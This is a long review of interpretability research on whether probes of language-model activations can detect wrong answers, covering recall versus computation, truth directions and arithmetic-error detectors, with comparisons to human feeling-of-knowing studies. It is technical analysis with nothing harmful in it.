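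These directions also affect behaviour. Adding the unknown-entity direction made the 2-billion-parameter chat model refuse almost every test question, and even a question about a famous player. Adding the known-entity direction made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it otherwise declined to discuss. The unknown-entity direction also reduced the weight that later attention heads gave to the name, so it interferes with the last step of recall.

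A model can be familiar with a name and still answer incorrectly. For example, it may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because it strongly associates Obama with Chicago. Cheang and colleagues separated such errors from others by blocking the path from the subject to later tokens. In Llama-3-8B, 1,406 errors depended on that path more than the average correct answer did, and the other 7,381 did not. Existing detectors distinguished the 7,381 errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, but their AUROC was only 0.48 to 0.69 for the 1,406 errors that came from strong associations.

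### What would the counterpart be for a calculation?

The model has seen both numbers and the minus sign in "226 − 68 =" many times, so there is no unfamiliar name for it to detect. Its familiarity with the parts is little help in predicting whether it will subtract correctly.

A model might instead represent that it usually fails at a certain type of problem, such as multiplying three-digit numbers. That would help predict errors, but it would measure only difficulty. A closer counterpart to recognising a name would be a signal of how strongly the heuristics agree on one answer. This signal could form only at the end of the sum and fairly late in the model, after the heuristics have acted, whereas the model can recognise a name in its middle layers, before it has read what the question asks about that name.

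Another possible source is a general signal of uncertainty. Ferrando and colleagues looked at the token just before the answer in a small Gemma chat model, excluding questions the model refused. The best direction separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. On ordinary text, it was active where information was missing, for example in a news report of a fire whose cause was still under investigation. A direction this general might also be active on a calculation the model can't do.

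Ferrando and colleagues tested only questions about entities, and they warn that the self-knowledge they found may be specific to recall. Their method for choosing directions would also suit a test on arithmetic. They scored each direction by the entity type on which it did worst, which ruled out directions that worked only for films. A researcher could likewise require a direction to separate right from wrong answers within each arithmetic operation, which would rule out directions that only detect multiplication.

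### Where a probe's verdict comes from

The experiments so far trace how a model produces an answer. Luo and colleagues instead traced how information reaches a probe that classifies the finished answer as true or false. They call the probe's output question-anchored if it depends on information flowing from the question to the answer, and answer-anchored if the answer's text alone is enough.

They tested 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, including base models, instruction-tuned models and models trained for reasoning. The questions came from PopQA, TriviaQA, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. GPT-4o marked the key words. In "What is the capital of South Carolina?", these are "capital" and "South Carolina", and the key word in the answer is "Columbia".

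They sorted the verdicts by using attention knockout to stop later tokens from reading the key question words. Verdicts that flipped counted as question-anchored, and the rest as answer-anchored. Blocking random question words had much less effect. Two other experiments tested whether the groups also differ in ways that don't follow from this definition.

For token patching, Luo and colleagues took questions that the model had answered correctly and replaced the key words with those from another question. If a question is no longer about South Carolina, for example, the answer "Columbia" is usually wrong, and a good probe should change its verdict. Question-anchored verdicts flipped far more often than answer-anchored ones. This is a weakness of answer-anchored verdicts, because a probe that still labels "Columbia" correct after the state has changed isn't measuring whether the answer fits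 the question.

The answer-only test, in which answer-anchored verdicts barely changed, doesn't identify which features of the answer the probe uses.

The link between question-anchored verdicts and well-known subjects fits Geva and colleagues' account of recall. A familiar name gives the model much more information to compare with the answer than an obscure one does, so the answer's own text matters more when the subject is obscure.

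### Using both pathways

A probe on the unmodified activations could predict which pathway a verdict would depend on, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.93 across the four question sets and three models. Luo and colleagues used this to combine two specialised probes in what they call a mixture of probes:

p = π × p<sub>Q</sub> + (1 − π) × p<sub>A</sub>

Here p<sub>Q</sub> and p<sub>A</sub> are the error probabilities from the probes for question-anchored and answer-anchored cases, and π is the estimated probability that the case is question-anchored. If π is 0.8, p<sub>Q</sub> is 0.9 and p<sub>A</sub> is 0.4, the combined probability is 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.80.

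Their other method, pathway reweighting, strengthens or weakens the connection between the answer and the key question words, depending on the predicted pathway. It changes only the activations used for detection, not the model's answers. The table shows AUROCs for Llama-3-8B.

| Method | PopQA | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary probe | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
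| Two ordinary probes combined | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Mixture of specialised probes | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Pathway reweighting | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

Luo and colleagues claim gains of up to 10% for the two methods together. Across six base models, the mixture improved on an ordinary probe by 0.01 to 0.06 AUROC, and reweighting improved on it by 0.02 to 0.12. In their reported HotpotQA results, most of the mixture's gain came from using two probes instead of one, since two ordinary probes did almost as well.

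### The pathways are not recall and computation

All four question sets are factual, so their results don't justify treating question-anchored verdicts as recall and answer-anchored ones as computation. Within these sets, the answer-anchored pathway is associated with facts the model doesn't know well, rather than facts it has derived.

For calculations, the association might be reversed. If a model answers "What is 37 + 15?" with just "52", the answer alone doesn't show whether it is right, so a useful truth signal would have to draw on the question. If the model writes "37 + 15 = 52", the answer contains everything needed to check it. The pathway for a computed answer may therefore depend mostly on whether the model writes out the calculation.

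HotpotQA comes closest to testing this because its questions combine facts. A question might ask where a film's director was born, or which of two people is older. Both pathways appeared there too, and the probe told them apart with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.92. But Luo and colleagues didn't separate the questions by the number of facts they require, and they didn't check whether a model had combined the facts or just associated the answer with words in the question. The result extends the two pathways beyond single facts but doesn't show how they apply to a calculation.

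### Can activations reveal which process the model used?

If a probe could detect whether a model recalled or computed an answer, a developer could choose a truth probe suited to that kind of answer. In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report a direction that might make this possible. It is the difference between the model's mean activations on questions that call for reasoning and on questions that call for memory, taken at the last token before the answer. The reasoning questions included GSM8K, and the memory questions included PopQA.

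In all four model families tested, the direction separated reasoning questions from memory questions, most clearly in the middle layers. Programming tasks, which need both memory and reasoning, fell near the boundary. Pushing activations towards the reasoning side for reasoning questions, and towards the memory side for memory questions, improved accuracy on both.

GSM8K and PopQA also differ in length, vocabulary and the kind of answer they require. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* that such differences can produce the whole effect. They gave the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, meant to test deduction, induction and abduction (inferring the best explanation) respectively. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. Because each type came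 from its own benchmark, the probe could have learned to recognise the benchmark instead.

The researchers then removed everything in the activations that they could predict linearly from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They conclude from this that the separation was "entirely format-driven".

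That conclusion doesn't follow, because subtracting each benchmark's average also removes the average differences between types of reasoning. If the deductive questions average 5 along some direction, the inductive ones 1 and the abductive ones −3, the subtraction centres all three groups on 0, whether the differences came from wording or from reasoning. This made a result near chance almost certain. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may remove real signal, and suggest that future work remove only the effects of the number of options and response length.

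Their other controls are less conclusive than they seem:

- **Number of options.** When they kept only the two benchmarks with four answer options, the probe remained nearly perfect, so the number of options can't explain everything. A probe given only that number reportedly scored 33.3%. This is puzzling, because all the abductive questions and no others had two options, which should allow an accuracy of about 67%.
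- **Written reasoning.** They matched each of the model's solutions to the most similar of three descriptions of reasoning types. The match agreed with the benchmark's type in 42.5% of cases, only slightly above chance, although the model answered 86% of the questions correctly. Similarity to a short description is a crude measure of how a model reasons.
- **Steering.** Pushing the model from one type of reasoning towards another corrected 40.0% of its earlier mistakes, compared with 31.7% for random directions (p = 0.286). The test covered at most 15 questions, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

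The experiment shows that perfect accuracy proves little when each type of reasoning has its own dataset. It doesn't test recall against computation, but the warning applies to any comparison of PopQA with GSM8K. Hong and colleagues partly address this problem by using a single benchmark, MMLU-Pro, and having GPT-4o rate how much reasoning each question needs. The ratings correlated with the questions' positions along their direction at 0.84 in Llama-3-8B and 0.75 in Mistral-7B. The questions are all multiple-choice, but those that need more reasoning probably also contain more numbers and formulas.

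A deeper problem is that the labels describe whether a question calls for recall or computation, not which one the model used. Researchers could separate the two by having a model memorise the answers to a random half of a set of sums, then testing whether a probe can distinguish that half from the rest. Both halves would have the same format, so only the process should differ. Researchers could then check the labels by switching off the relevant heuristic neurons. If the model still gives the same answer to a sum, it probably recalled it.

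*Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts that one direction can separate reasoning questions from factual ones, but raises doubts about whether that direction stays the same after further training. Researchers may therefore need to find even a valid direction again as a model changes.

### Why a linear truth signal might arise

Ravfogel and colleagues theorize that models separate true from false statements because false statements tend to occur together, so detecting one helps a model predict the next. In 2,913 news articles with labelled events, two events from the same article were both marked as false about twice as often as expected by chance.

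Their toy data consist of two subject–attribute pairs, such as "France, Paris, Italy, Rome". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. If there are many possible attributes, knowing which case applies reduces the average error on the second attribute by

H(ρ) = −ρ log<sub>2</sub> ρ − (1 − ρ) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − ρ)

The benefit is 1 bit when half of the examples are true, but only about 0.08 bits when 99% are true, as in the main experiments. This was still enough to produce a truth signal, which appeared abruptly after about 7,500 training batches. The model had memorised the facts within the first 1,000.

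The signal comes from comparing what the model recalls with what it reads. In simplified form, after reading "France, Rome" the model adds up

(Paris − Rome) + (Italy − France)

where each word stands for a vector of length 1 at right angles to the others. Paris is the attribute it recalls for France, and Italy is the subject it recalls for Rome. For the true pair "France, Paris", everything cancels and the sum is 0. For the false pair, the four vectors remain, and the sum has length 2.

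The model rescales each vector to a fixed length before passing it on, which turns a difference in length into a direction that a linear probe can use. Suppose the fixed length is 1 and the vector also has a constant component of length 1, at right angles to the rest. A true pair then has total length 1, so the constant component stays at 1 after rescaling. A false pair has total length √(1 + 4), or about 2.24, so the constant component shrinks to 0.45. True and false pairs now differ along that component, and a linear probe can separate them.

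Larger models behave in some of the ways the theory predicts. The probability Llama-3-8B gave the right word was about 4.6 times lower after false sentences than after true ones, and adding a truth direction tended to raise it again. These results don't establish that Llama-3-8B uses the mechanism in the theory, which Ravfogel and colleagues present as one of several possible ones.

The theory only partly covers derived statements. Its explanation of why models learn a truth signal could apply to them, since a text with one wrong calculation may well contain others. But its mechanism depends on comparing the text with a stored attribute. Ravfogel and colleagues give "2 + 2 = 4" as an example of a true statement, but a model can memorise that. They also say that real text contains logical dependencies beyond their set-up, such as inferring that A is in C because A is in B and B is in C.

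In principle, a model could compare a computed result with a stated one in the same way. It would have to finish the computation before the layers that make the comparison, and Bertolazzi and colleagues found that this doesn't always happen in word problems. Researchers could extend the toy experiment by training a model on chains such as "A is in B" and "B is in C", leaving out some of the conclusions that follow, and testing whether those conclusions fall on the true side of the line learned from stored facts.

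## How does human confidence differ between remembering an answer and working it out?

People also have to judge whether they know an answer and whether the answer they give is right. Psychologists study these judgements by asking people to rate their confidence and then testing them. A feeling of knowing is the sense, before answering, that the answer is in memory. A feeling of rightness is the sense that the first answer that came to mind is correct. Most of the research concerns memory, but some experiments use arithmetic, where the same person can recall one answer and calculate the next.

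### Choosing to retrieve or compute

In *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, Reder and Ritter (1992) trained people on unfamiliar problems such as 23 × 27. People have to calculate the answer the first time they see such a problem, but they can recall it after enough repetitions. Each time a problem appeared, participants first had to say whether they would retrieve the answer or compute it.

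*To Calculate or Not to Calculate* (Schunn, Reder and colleagues, 1997) describes the timing. People had 850 milliseconds to choose between retrieving and computing the answer, which Reder and Ritter considered too short to recall it first. They then had 1.4 seconds to start answering if they chose to retrieve, or 20 seconds if they chose to compute. Correct answers retrieved in time earned by far the largest reward. In Schunn and colleagues' own version of the experiment, they earned 50 points, compared with 5 for a correct answer computed in time. Without such a bonus, people could have avoided risk by always computing.

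People in the 1992 experiment were good at choosing whether to retrieve an answer or compute it. Paynter, Reder and Kieffaber (2009), in *Knowing we know before we know*, put the accuracy of these choices at a d′ of 2.04. This measure is the distance between two overlapping distributions, in standard deviations. If both distributions are normal and equally wide, a d′ of 2.04 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.93. The figure may be somewhat too high, because the scoring counted a choice to compute as a missed retrieval only if the person still answered correctly within the short deadline, and people who chose to compute had no reason to hurry.

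Reder and Ritter then separated knowledge of the answer from familiarity with the problem. In their second experiment, people practised 18 problems, half using multiplication and half using an invented operation called sharp. To work out 24 # 36, you add the tens digits (5), add the ones digits (10), multiply the two sums and triple the result, which gives 150. Among the practised problems, the researchers mixed in some that paired familiar numbers with the other operation, so someone who had practised 24 × 36 might see 24 # 36. People didn't know the answers to these changed problems, but they chose to retrieve an answer as often as they did for the problems they had practised.

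### Could people have recalled the wrong answer?

Perhaps people saw 24 # 36, mistook it for 24 × 36, and started to recall 864. Their choice would then depend on a remembered answer, though the wrong one. Schunn and colleagues tested this by showing some problems repeatedly but rarely letting people answer them. On about five of every seven showings, the screen went blank as soon as people made their choice.

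People knew the answers to only 9.6% of the rarely answered problems, compared with 25.9% of the others. Yet they weren't reluctant to choose retrieval for the rarely answered problems, although they should have been if they were detecting a remembered answer. Answering a problem did make people more likely to choose retrieval later, but this effect disappeared once Schunn and colleagues accounted for how long people had looked at each problem.

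Schunn and colleagues explain these choices with a model in which every number, operation and problem has a single level of activation (unrelated to the activation vectors of a language model). When a problem appears, each of its parts divides activation among the practised problems that contain it. Suppose 24 and 36 each belong to two practised problems, × belongs to nine, and each has 50 units to divide equally. When 24 × 36 appears, the practised problem 24 × 36 receives 25 units from each number and about 6 from the multiplication sign. When 24 # 36 appears, that practised problem still receives the 50 units from the numbers. In the model, the feeling of knowing depends on the activation of the most active problem, so changing the operation hardly affects it.

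With a separate threshold for each person, the model accounted for 85% of the variation in how often people in the 1992 experiment chose to retrieve. Much of that fit came from the thresholds, since the model still accounted for 54% after Schunn and colleagues shuffled each person's predictions. But the model also explains how a feeling of knowing can come before retrieval, because activation reaches the problem before it reaches the answer.

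### A signal within 200 milliseconds

Paynter and colleagues repeated the task while recording electrical activity from the scalps of 35 people. The choice deadline and the points stayed the same, but people had 2 seconds to type a remembered answer and 25 seconds to calculate one. The main analysis covered 19 people, because nine never retrieved a correct answer in time and technical problems ruled out another seven.

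The recordings began to differ about 200 milliseconds after a problem appeared. Problems that people had seen more often produced a stronger positive signal over the front and centre of the head, from 180 to 280 milliseconds and again from 300 to 550. Among problems seen 11 to 20 times, the signal was also stronger when people went on to retrieve the answer correctly than when they calculated it.

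That last comparison suggests that the brain registers more than familiarity. However, 11 to 20 showings is a wide range, and people chose retrieval more often the more times they had seen a problem. The correct retrievals may therefore have come mostly from problems shown closer to 20 times, so familiarity could still explain the difference.

When people chose to retrieve and failed, the recorded signal was no stronger than when they calculated. Paynter and colleagues conclude that the recordings were a better predictor than people's own choices of whether they could retrieve an answer. The evidence for this is thin, because it rests on finding no significant difference with an average of only 4.8 failed retrievals per person.

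### How people sense that a fact is in memory

The oldest explanation is that people detect the memory itself. Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, asked people who couldn't recall an answer to predict whether they would recognise it. Their predictions were fairly accurate, and Hart proposed that a monitoring process checks whether an item is in memory before a person searches for it. If this is right, anything that strengthens the memory should also strengthen the feeling of knowing the answer.

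Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992), in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, tested what affects the feeling of knowing, using pairs of items in which the first was the cue for the second. People recalled the second item better if they had generated it themselves instead of reading it, but their feeling of knowing was no stronger. Seeing the cue beforehand, in a task where they rated how pleasant it was, strengthened the feeling of knowing without improving recall. But in a later experiment with general-knowledge questions, exposure to the answer also raised the feeling of knowing, so familiarity with the cue may not be the only influence.

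Koriat (1993) proposed that people judge whether they know an answer from whatever comes to mind as they search for it, whether or not it is correct. In one experiment, people studied nonsense strings of letters, recalled as many letters as they could and predicted whether they would recognise the whole string. Their feeling of knowing rose with the number of wrong letters they recalled as well as the number of right ones.

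This way of judging is quite accurate most of the time, because what comes to mind is usually right. In Koriat's experiment, the number of letters recalled predicted recognition about as well as the feeling of knowing did (rank correlations of 0.58 and 0.55). This way of judging fails on questions that bring the wrong things to mind. When researchers asked Israeli participants which US state Yale University is in, nobody got it right, and 42% gave a wrong answer. Those who gave no answer estimated their chance of recognising the right state at 45%, but only 8% recognised it.

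### Familiarity first, partial answers later

*The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics* (Koriat and Levy-Sadot, 2001), which discusses the Yale example, combines the two explanations. In this account, familiarity with the question produces an early feeling of knowing and determines whether a person searches memory at all. Partial answers can add to the feeling only if the search starts. That would explain why a question about the College of William and Mary, a less familiar name, produced no answers and little feeling of knowing, although the possible answers were the same US states.

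They tested this with 18 sets of four questions. The questions in each set paired a familiar or unfamiliar subject with a category that has many or few well-known members, such as composers or choreographers. Forty students tried to answer, then estimated their chance of picking the right answer from four options, so 25% meant a guess. The table uses one set as an example, but the numbers are averages over all the sets. The recall figures come from an earlier group, who had to answer every question.

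| Question | Feeling of knowing | Correct recall |
|---|---|---|
| Who composed the music for *Swan Lake*? | 55% | 11% |
| Who was the choreographer of *Swan Lake*? | 43% | 5% |
| Who composed the music for *The Legend of Joseph*? | 34% | 11% |
| Who was the choreographer of *The Legend of Joseph*? | 32% | 3% |

More possible answers raised the feeling of knowing by about 12 points for familiar subjects but by only about 2 points for unfamiliar ones. Differences in difficulty can't explain this gap, because more possible answers went with better recall for unfamiliar subjects too. In a second experiment, the same pattern appeared when people judged after a delay but not when they judged immediately, as we would expect if partial answers take time to come to mind.

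Having any answer had an even larger effect on confidence. People who wrote down an answer put their chance of recognising the right one at 77% on average, compared with 37% for people who wrote nothing. Only a quarter of the written answers were correct.

### Confidence in answers people work out

People often reach an answer to a reasoning problem before they have checked it. *Feelings of error in reasoning* (2014) describes work by Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook on logic problems, in which people's first, intuitive answer came with a feeling of rightness. In their 2011 experiments, people gave the first answer that came to mind, rated how right it felt, and then had as long as they liked to reconsider.

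Ackerman and Thompson (2017), in *Meta-Reasoning*, report that people who felt surer of their first answer spent less time rethinking it and changed it less often. But that feeling depends heavily on how quickly the answer came. Suppose some artists are beekeepers and all chemists are artists. Many people readily accept that some beekeepers are chemists, although this doesn't follow, since the artists who keep bees might not include any chemists. The conclusion fits a simple rule of thumb, which is to repeat the weaker quantifier in the premises, here "some" rather than "all". People accepted conclusions of this form more quickly and felt surer of them, whether or not they were valid.

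Speed can also cause confidence rather than just accompany it. In a journal review also called *Meta-Reasoning*, Ackerman and Thompson describe an experiment by Topolinski and Reber in which people judged proposed solutions to equations and word puzzles. People were more likely to accept a solution, even a wrong one, when it appeared 50 milliseconds after the problem rather than 150 or 300.

The best-known misleading problem concerns a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together, where the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 by itself. The right answer is 5 cents. Most people have the skill to work this out, but a strong feeling that the easy answer is right can stop them from checking it. They may also just not care enough to check.

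People have some sense of when they make such mistakes. They are less confident on problems that suggest two conflicting answers, and these problems are harder on average, so their confidence is useful in this respect. They also report a stronger feeling that something went wrong after wrong answers than after right ones. Researchers have found this with problems like the bat and ball and with a mental arithmetic task, in which people judge whether the middle number of a triplet such as 12, 21, 30 is the average of the other two.

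Overall, though, confidence is a poor guide to whether people have reasoned correctly. Ackerman and Thompson write that its correlation with accuracy is modest on simple reasoning tasks and can be zero on difficult ones. They add that it can also be zero on difficult memory tasks, so difficulty explains part of the difference between remembering and reasoning.

### What carries over from memory to reasoning

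Ease and familiarity affect confidence in much the same way whether people remember an answer or work it out. They trust answers that come easily, and they trust familiar material. People are more confident about logic problems with familiar content, but they may solve them less well because they rely on their existing beliefs about the subject instead of the premises.

Ackerman and Thompson also argue that some cues, such as ease of reading, work differently in learning and reasoning. People learn items better in a hard-to-read typeface, but don't expect to. The typeface of a reasoning problem affects neither its perceived difficulty nor its actual difficulty. This is weak evidence that the cue works differently, because the typeface affected how well people learned but didn't affect their judgements in either case.

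The larger difference is that reasoning takes longer, so confidence can change along the way. When researchers ask for a rating every few seconds, confidence tends to rise as people work, and it jumps if they solve the problem by sudden insight. People also lower their standards over time. Early on, they answer only if they are fairly sure, but later they may give an answer with as little as 20% confidence, even when they can say "I don't know". A person's final confidence therefore reflects how long they were willing to work as well as the quality of the answer.

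Much less is known about confidence before a person starts to reason. The counterpart to the feeling of knowing is a judgement of whether the problem is solvable. The limited evidence suggests that it too can rely on misleading cues. People think that the letters HIWEN will be easier to rearrange into a word than HNWEI, because they can pronounce them, but the pronounceable version is actually harder. (The word is "whine".)

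### Does good judgement extend across tasks?

A person's confidence can distinguish right answers from wrong ones well and still be too high or too low overall. Suppose one person reports 90% confidence in right answers and 80% in wrong ones, and another reports 60% and 50%. Both distinguish right from wrong equally well, so their AUROC would be the same, but the first is much more confident.

Ackerman and Thompson report that people who are confident, or overconfident, on one reasoning task tend to be so on others. The ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is less consistent across tasks, although people who have it tend to perform better. Training can also affect confidence and this ability separately. When researchers taught students to solve difficult logic problems, the students became less overconfident but no better at telling which of their answers were right.

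The low consistency may partly be noise. Estimating how well someone can tell their right answers from their wrong ones requires enough of both, so estimates from a short test would vary a lot even if the ability were stable. The comparison also covers only reasoning tasks, so it doesn't show whether someone who judges their own memory well also judges their own reasoning well.

### Three predictions for language models

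If models resemble people, signals read before the answer should track how familiar the parts of a question are, even when familiarity doesn't help the model answer. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning a model on problems such as 24 × 36, without the answers, and then giving it 24 # 36. A probe for expected correctness should score this problem higher than a # problem with new numbers, even though the model solves both equally rarely. The known-entity directions described earlier already respond to familiar names in this way. The failure of a trivia-trained probe on word problems would also make sense, because almost any school word problem consists of familiar words and numbers.

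Truth signals read after the answer should follow how easily and consistently the model arrived at it. Researchers could measure how early in the layers the answer becomes readable, or how often the model gives the same answer over 30 attempts. Response time wouldn't work, because a model runs through the same layers for each token whether the sum is easy or hard. The most useful cases to test should be mistakes the model makes almost every time, like people's answer that the ball costs 10 cents, and right answers it gives only occasionally. A probe that follows consistency would score the mistakes higher. Orgad and colleagues' results suggest that consistency doesn't fully explain the signals, since their probe sometimes found the right answer when repeated attempts showed no preference for it.

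Recall and computation should also share part of their signal. The human results suggest that the general level of confidence should carry over between them better than the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers could test this by measuring many models' confidence in their answers to trivia and arithmetic questions. Across models, overconfidence on the two kinds of question should correlate more strongly than AUROC, which measures the ability to separate right from wrong. This is the least secure of the three predictions, because the human evidence for it comes from comparing reasoning tasks with each other.

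### Where the comparison breaks down

A feeling of knowing is a person's own judgement, so its closest counterpart is a model's stated confidence. A probe is more like the scalp recordings, because a researcher reads it from outside. The probe can draw on information that the model doesn't use when it states its confidence, so it could avoid the errors that familiarity causes in people even if the model's stated confidence doesn't. Experiments on the three predictions should measure both the probe's output and the stated confidence.

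People can also respond to doubt by working on paper or thinking for another minute. A model that has to answer immediately can't, even if its activations contain a signal of doubt. Models that write out a chain of thought are more comparable to people because they can recheck a step, but the feeling of rightness is about the answer a person has before any such checking.

All of these studies are about accuracy. In the arithmetic experiments, people earned money for correct answers and had no reason to give an answer they thought was wrong. Those who were sure that the ball costs 10 cents were making an honest error. None of these experiments asked anyone to work out 5 cents and deliberately say 10, though someone doing that may feel very sure of the answer they are hiding.

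## Can a probe catch an honest mistake in reasoning?

A model can make an honest mistake on a word problem in at least two ways. Suppose a shop sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the model has to find the total. The right answer is 48 + 24 = 72. The model might set up the sum correctly but add wrong, getting 48 + 24 = 74. Or it might misread "half as many" as "twice as many" and set up the wrong sum, but add correctly, getting 48 + 96 = 144.

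| | Slip | Wrong set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Clips in May | 48 ÷ 2 = 24 | 48 × 2 = 96 |
| Total | 48 + 24 = 74 | 48 + 96 = 144 |
| False equations | The total | None |
| Final answer | Wrong | Wrong |

A probe that reads whether each equation is true can catch the arithmetic slip. It can't catch the wrong set-up, because 48 × 2 = 96 and 48 + 96 = 144 are both true. The false claim is that the shop sold 96 clips in May, and recognising that it is false requires comparing the equation with the question. A probe trained on answer correctness has a better chance, because its label is "wrong" in both cases. But it can catch the wrong set-up only if the activations distinguish problems the model misread from problems it read correctly.

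### Slips in written sums

Sun and colleagues built detectors for addition errors. The detectors read the activations of a small Gemma model at the equals sign, just before it writes the result. In one design, a probe predicts the first digit the model is about to write, and a second probe predicts the first digit of the correct sum. If the two disagree, the detector flags an error. Most of their five designs reached over 90% accuracy in the later layers, on a set where guessing would give 50%.

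The detectors check only the first digit, because almost all of the model's errors on three-digit sums included a wrong first digit. They would miss a slip like 74 for 72. A probe can find the correct digit even when the model writes a different one. Sun and colleagues suggest that this is because the activations contain partial, noisy information about the correct result, which the model doesn't fully use when it produces its output.

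Detectors trained on standalone sums also worked on written reasoning. The researchers gave the model word problems that require only addition and had it write each step as an equation. Without retraining, the detectors were about 85% accurate on these steps, close to the accuracy of detectors trained on the word problems themselves. When the model wrote its reasoning as ordinary text, the best detector was 72% accurate. Addition errors therefore seem to produce similar signals inside the model whether or not the sum is part of a longer solution.

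These accuracies come from sets balanced between right and wrong answers, but the model gets 98.6% of three-digit sums right. In 1,000 ordinary sums, a detector that is right 90% of the time would catch about 13 of the 14 errors but also flag about 99 correct sums, so only about one flag in nine would be justified. When asked to redo flagged steps in the word problems, the model corrected at most 11.8% of the 178 errors a detector had found, although with most prompts it left all 22 wrongly flagged steps correct.

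The detectors aren't designed to catch a wrong set-up, because they treat the sum of the two numbers the model wrote as the correct result. For "48 + 96 =", both probes should predict a 1, and the detector would flag nothing. In this experiment, the model solved only 29.6% of the word problems, although 94.1% of its properly formatted sums were correct. With three sums per problem, addition errors at that rate would affect about 17% of problems, so most failures must have come from something else, such as formatting errors or wrong set-ups.

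### Errors that the working repeats

A model may reread a solution and still miss a mistake in it. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that small models check a worked solution mainly by comparing its numbers with each other. The table shows how often each model both rejected a solution with an error and accepted the same solution without the error.

| Model | Wrong number in the sum only | Same wrong number in the sum and the final answer |
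|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 61% | 12% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99% | 3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88% | 12% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 90% | 41% |

The model with extra mathematical training was the best at detecting a mismatch and the worst at detecting a repeated error. To test the explanation, Bertolazzi and colleagues changed the attention patterns of two to six heads that compare numbers, using patterns from solutions whose numbers didn't match. All four models then became much better at rejecting repeated errors.

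A model that writes "48 + 24 = 74" will usually go on to say that the shop sold 74 clips. These models accept this kind of error, so a probe that reads the model's judgment of the solution would miss it. Sun and colleagues' detectors avoid this problem because they look for the correct sum.

In both columns of the table, the researchers planted the errors. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) does the same for longer problems, planting an error at a known step in 900 of its 1,400 solutions, so researchers know exactly where a probe should react. But an honest error comes from the model's own computation, and a model that gets 74 the first time may well get 74 again when it checks.

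### Reading how the model computed a step

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, examined the computation behind each written reasoning step, rather than a single vector. They replaced every MLP in Llama 3.1 8B with a transcoder, which is trained to imitate the MLP using only a few features at a time, many of which people can interpret. For each step, they graphed how these features influenced one another and the output. They then trained a classifier on statistics of the graph, such as how many features were active and how densely they were connected.

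They tested the method on Boolean expressions, on arithmetic with several operations, and on GSM8K word problems. The table shows the AUROC for detecting wrong steps.

| Trained on | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Arithmetic | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| GSM8K | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| All three | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.71 |

These results resemble those for truth directions. A classifier trained on one task transfers poorly, but one trained on all three comes close to the specialised classifiers on arithmetic and word problems. The gap between arithmetic and GSM8K is surprising because GSM8K problems are largely arithmetic. Perhaps many word-problem errors come from setting up the problem wrongly, which would look different from calculation errors, but Zhao and colleagues didn't report results by type of error.

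Ordinary probes did little better than guessing in this experiment, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.56. This does not necessarily contradict Sun and colleagues' result, because the probes used different activations. Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations over a whole step, while Sun and colleagues used those at the equals sign, where information about the result is concentrated. Zhao and colleagues also tried the last token of each step, which worked slightly worse than the average, but the model has already written its result by then.

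In one of their examples, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly found that 5 + 9 = 14 but then wrote 7 × 14 = 98 and 98 + 7 = 105. Every equation is true, but the model should have added 7 before multiplying. The classifier flagged the second step, and the researchers traced the error to an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147.

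A wrong set-up can therefore leave a detectable trace, at least when the model performs operations in the wrong order, but a single selected example can't show how often this happens. The method is also far from practical. To catch 95% of wrong steps, it would also have to flag 37% of correct steps in arithmetic and 80% in GSM8K, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge it needs too much computation for routine use.

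### Intermediate answers in reasoning models

Reasoning models are trained to write long chains of thought, in which they often reach an answer, recheck it and try again. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a probe can tell which of these intermediate answers are correct. They used QwQ-32B and five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which have 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, are smaller than DeepSeek-R1 and were trained on reasoning it wrote.

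They split each chain of thought wherever a word such as "wait" or "alternatively" seemed to mark a new line of reasoning. Another AI model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, extracted the answer from each part and compared it with the correct one. The probe read the reasoning model's last layer at the end of each part. It was a small neural network, though a linear probe often performed best.

The questions came from GSM8K, MATH and AIME, and from KnowLogic, a set of multiple-choice logic problems. Probes tested on the same kind of question they were trained on were 76% to 91% accurate on GSM8K, 80% to 89% on MATH, 75% to 91% on AIME and 62% to 78% on KnowLogic.

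A probe can have high accuracy and still miss most errors. For QwQ-32B on GSM8K, the probe was 83% accurate and recognised 99% of the right answers. But its macro F1, a score that gives right and wrong answers equal weight, was only 0.49, so it must have labelled nearly every answer as correct and caught very few mistakes.

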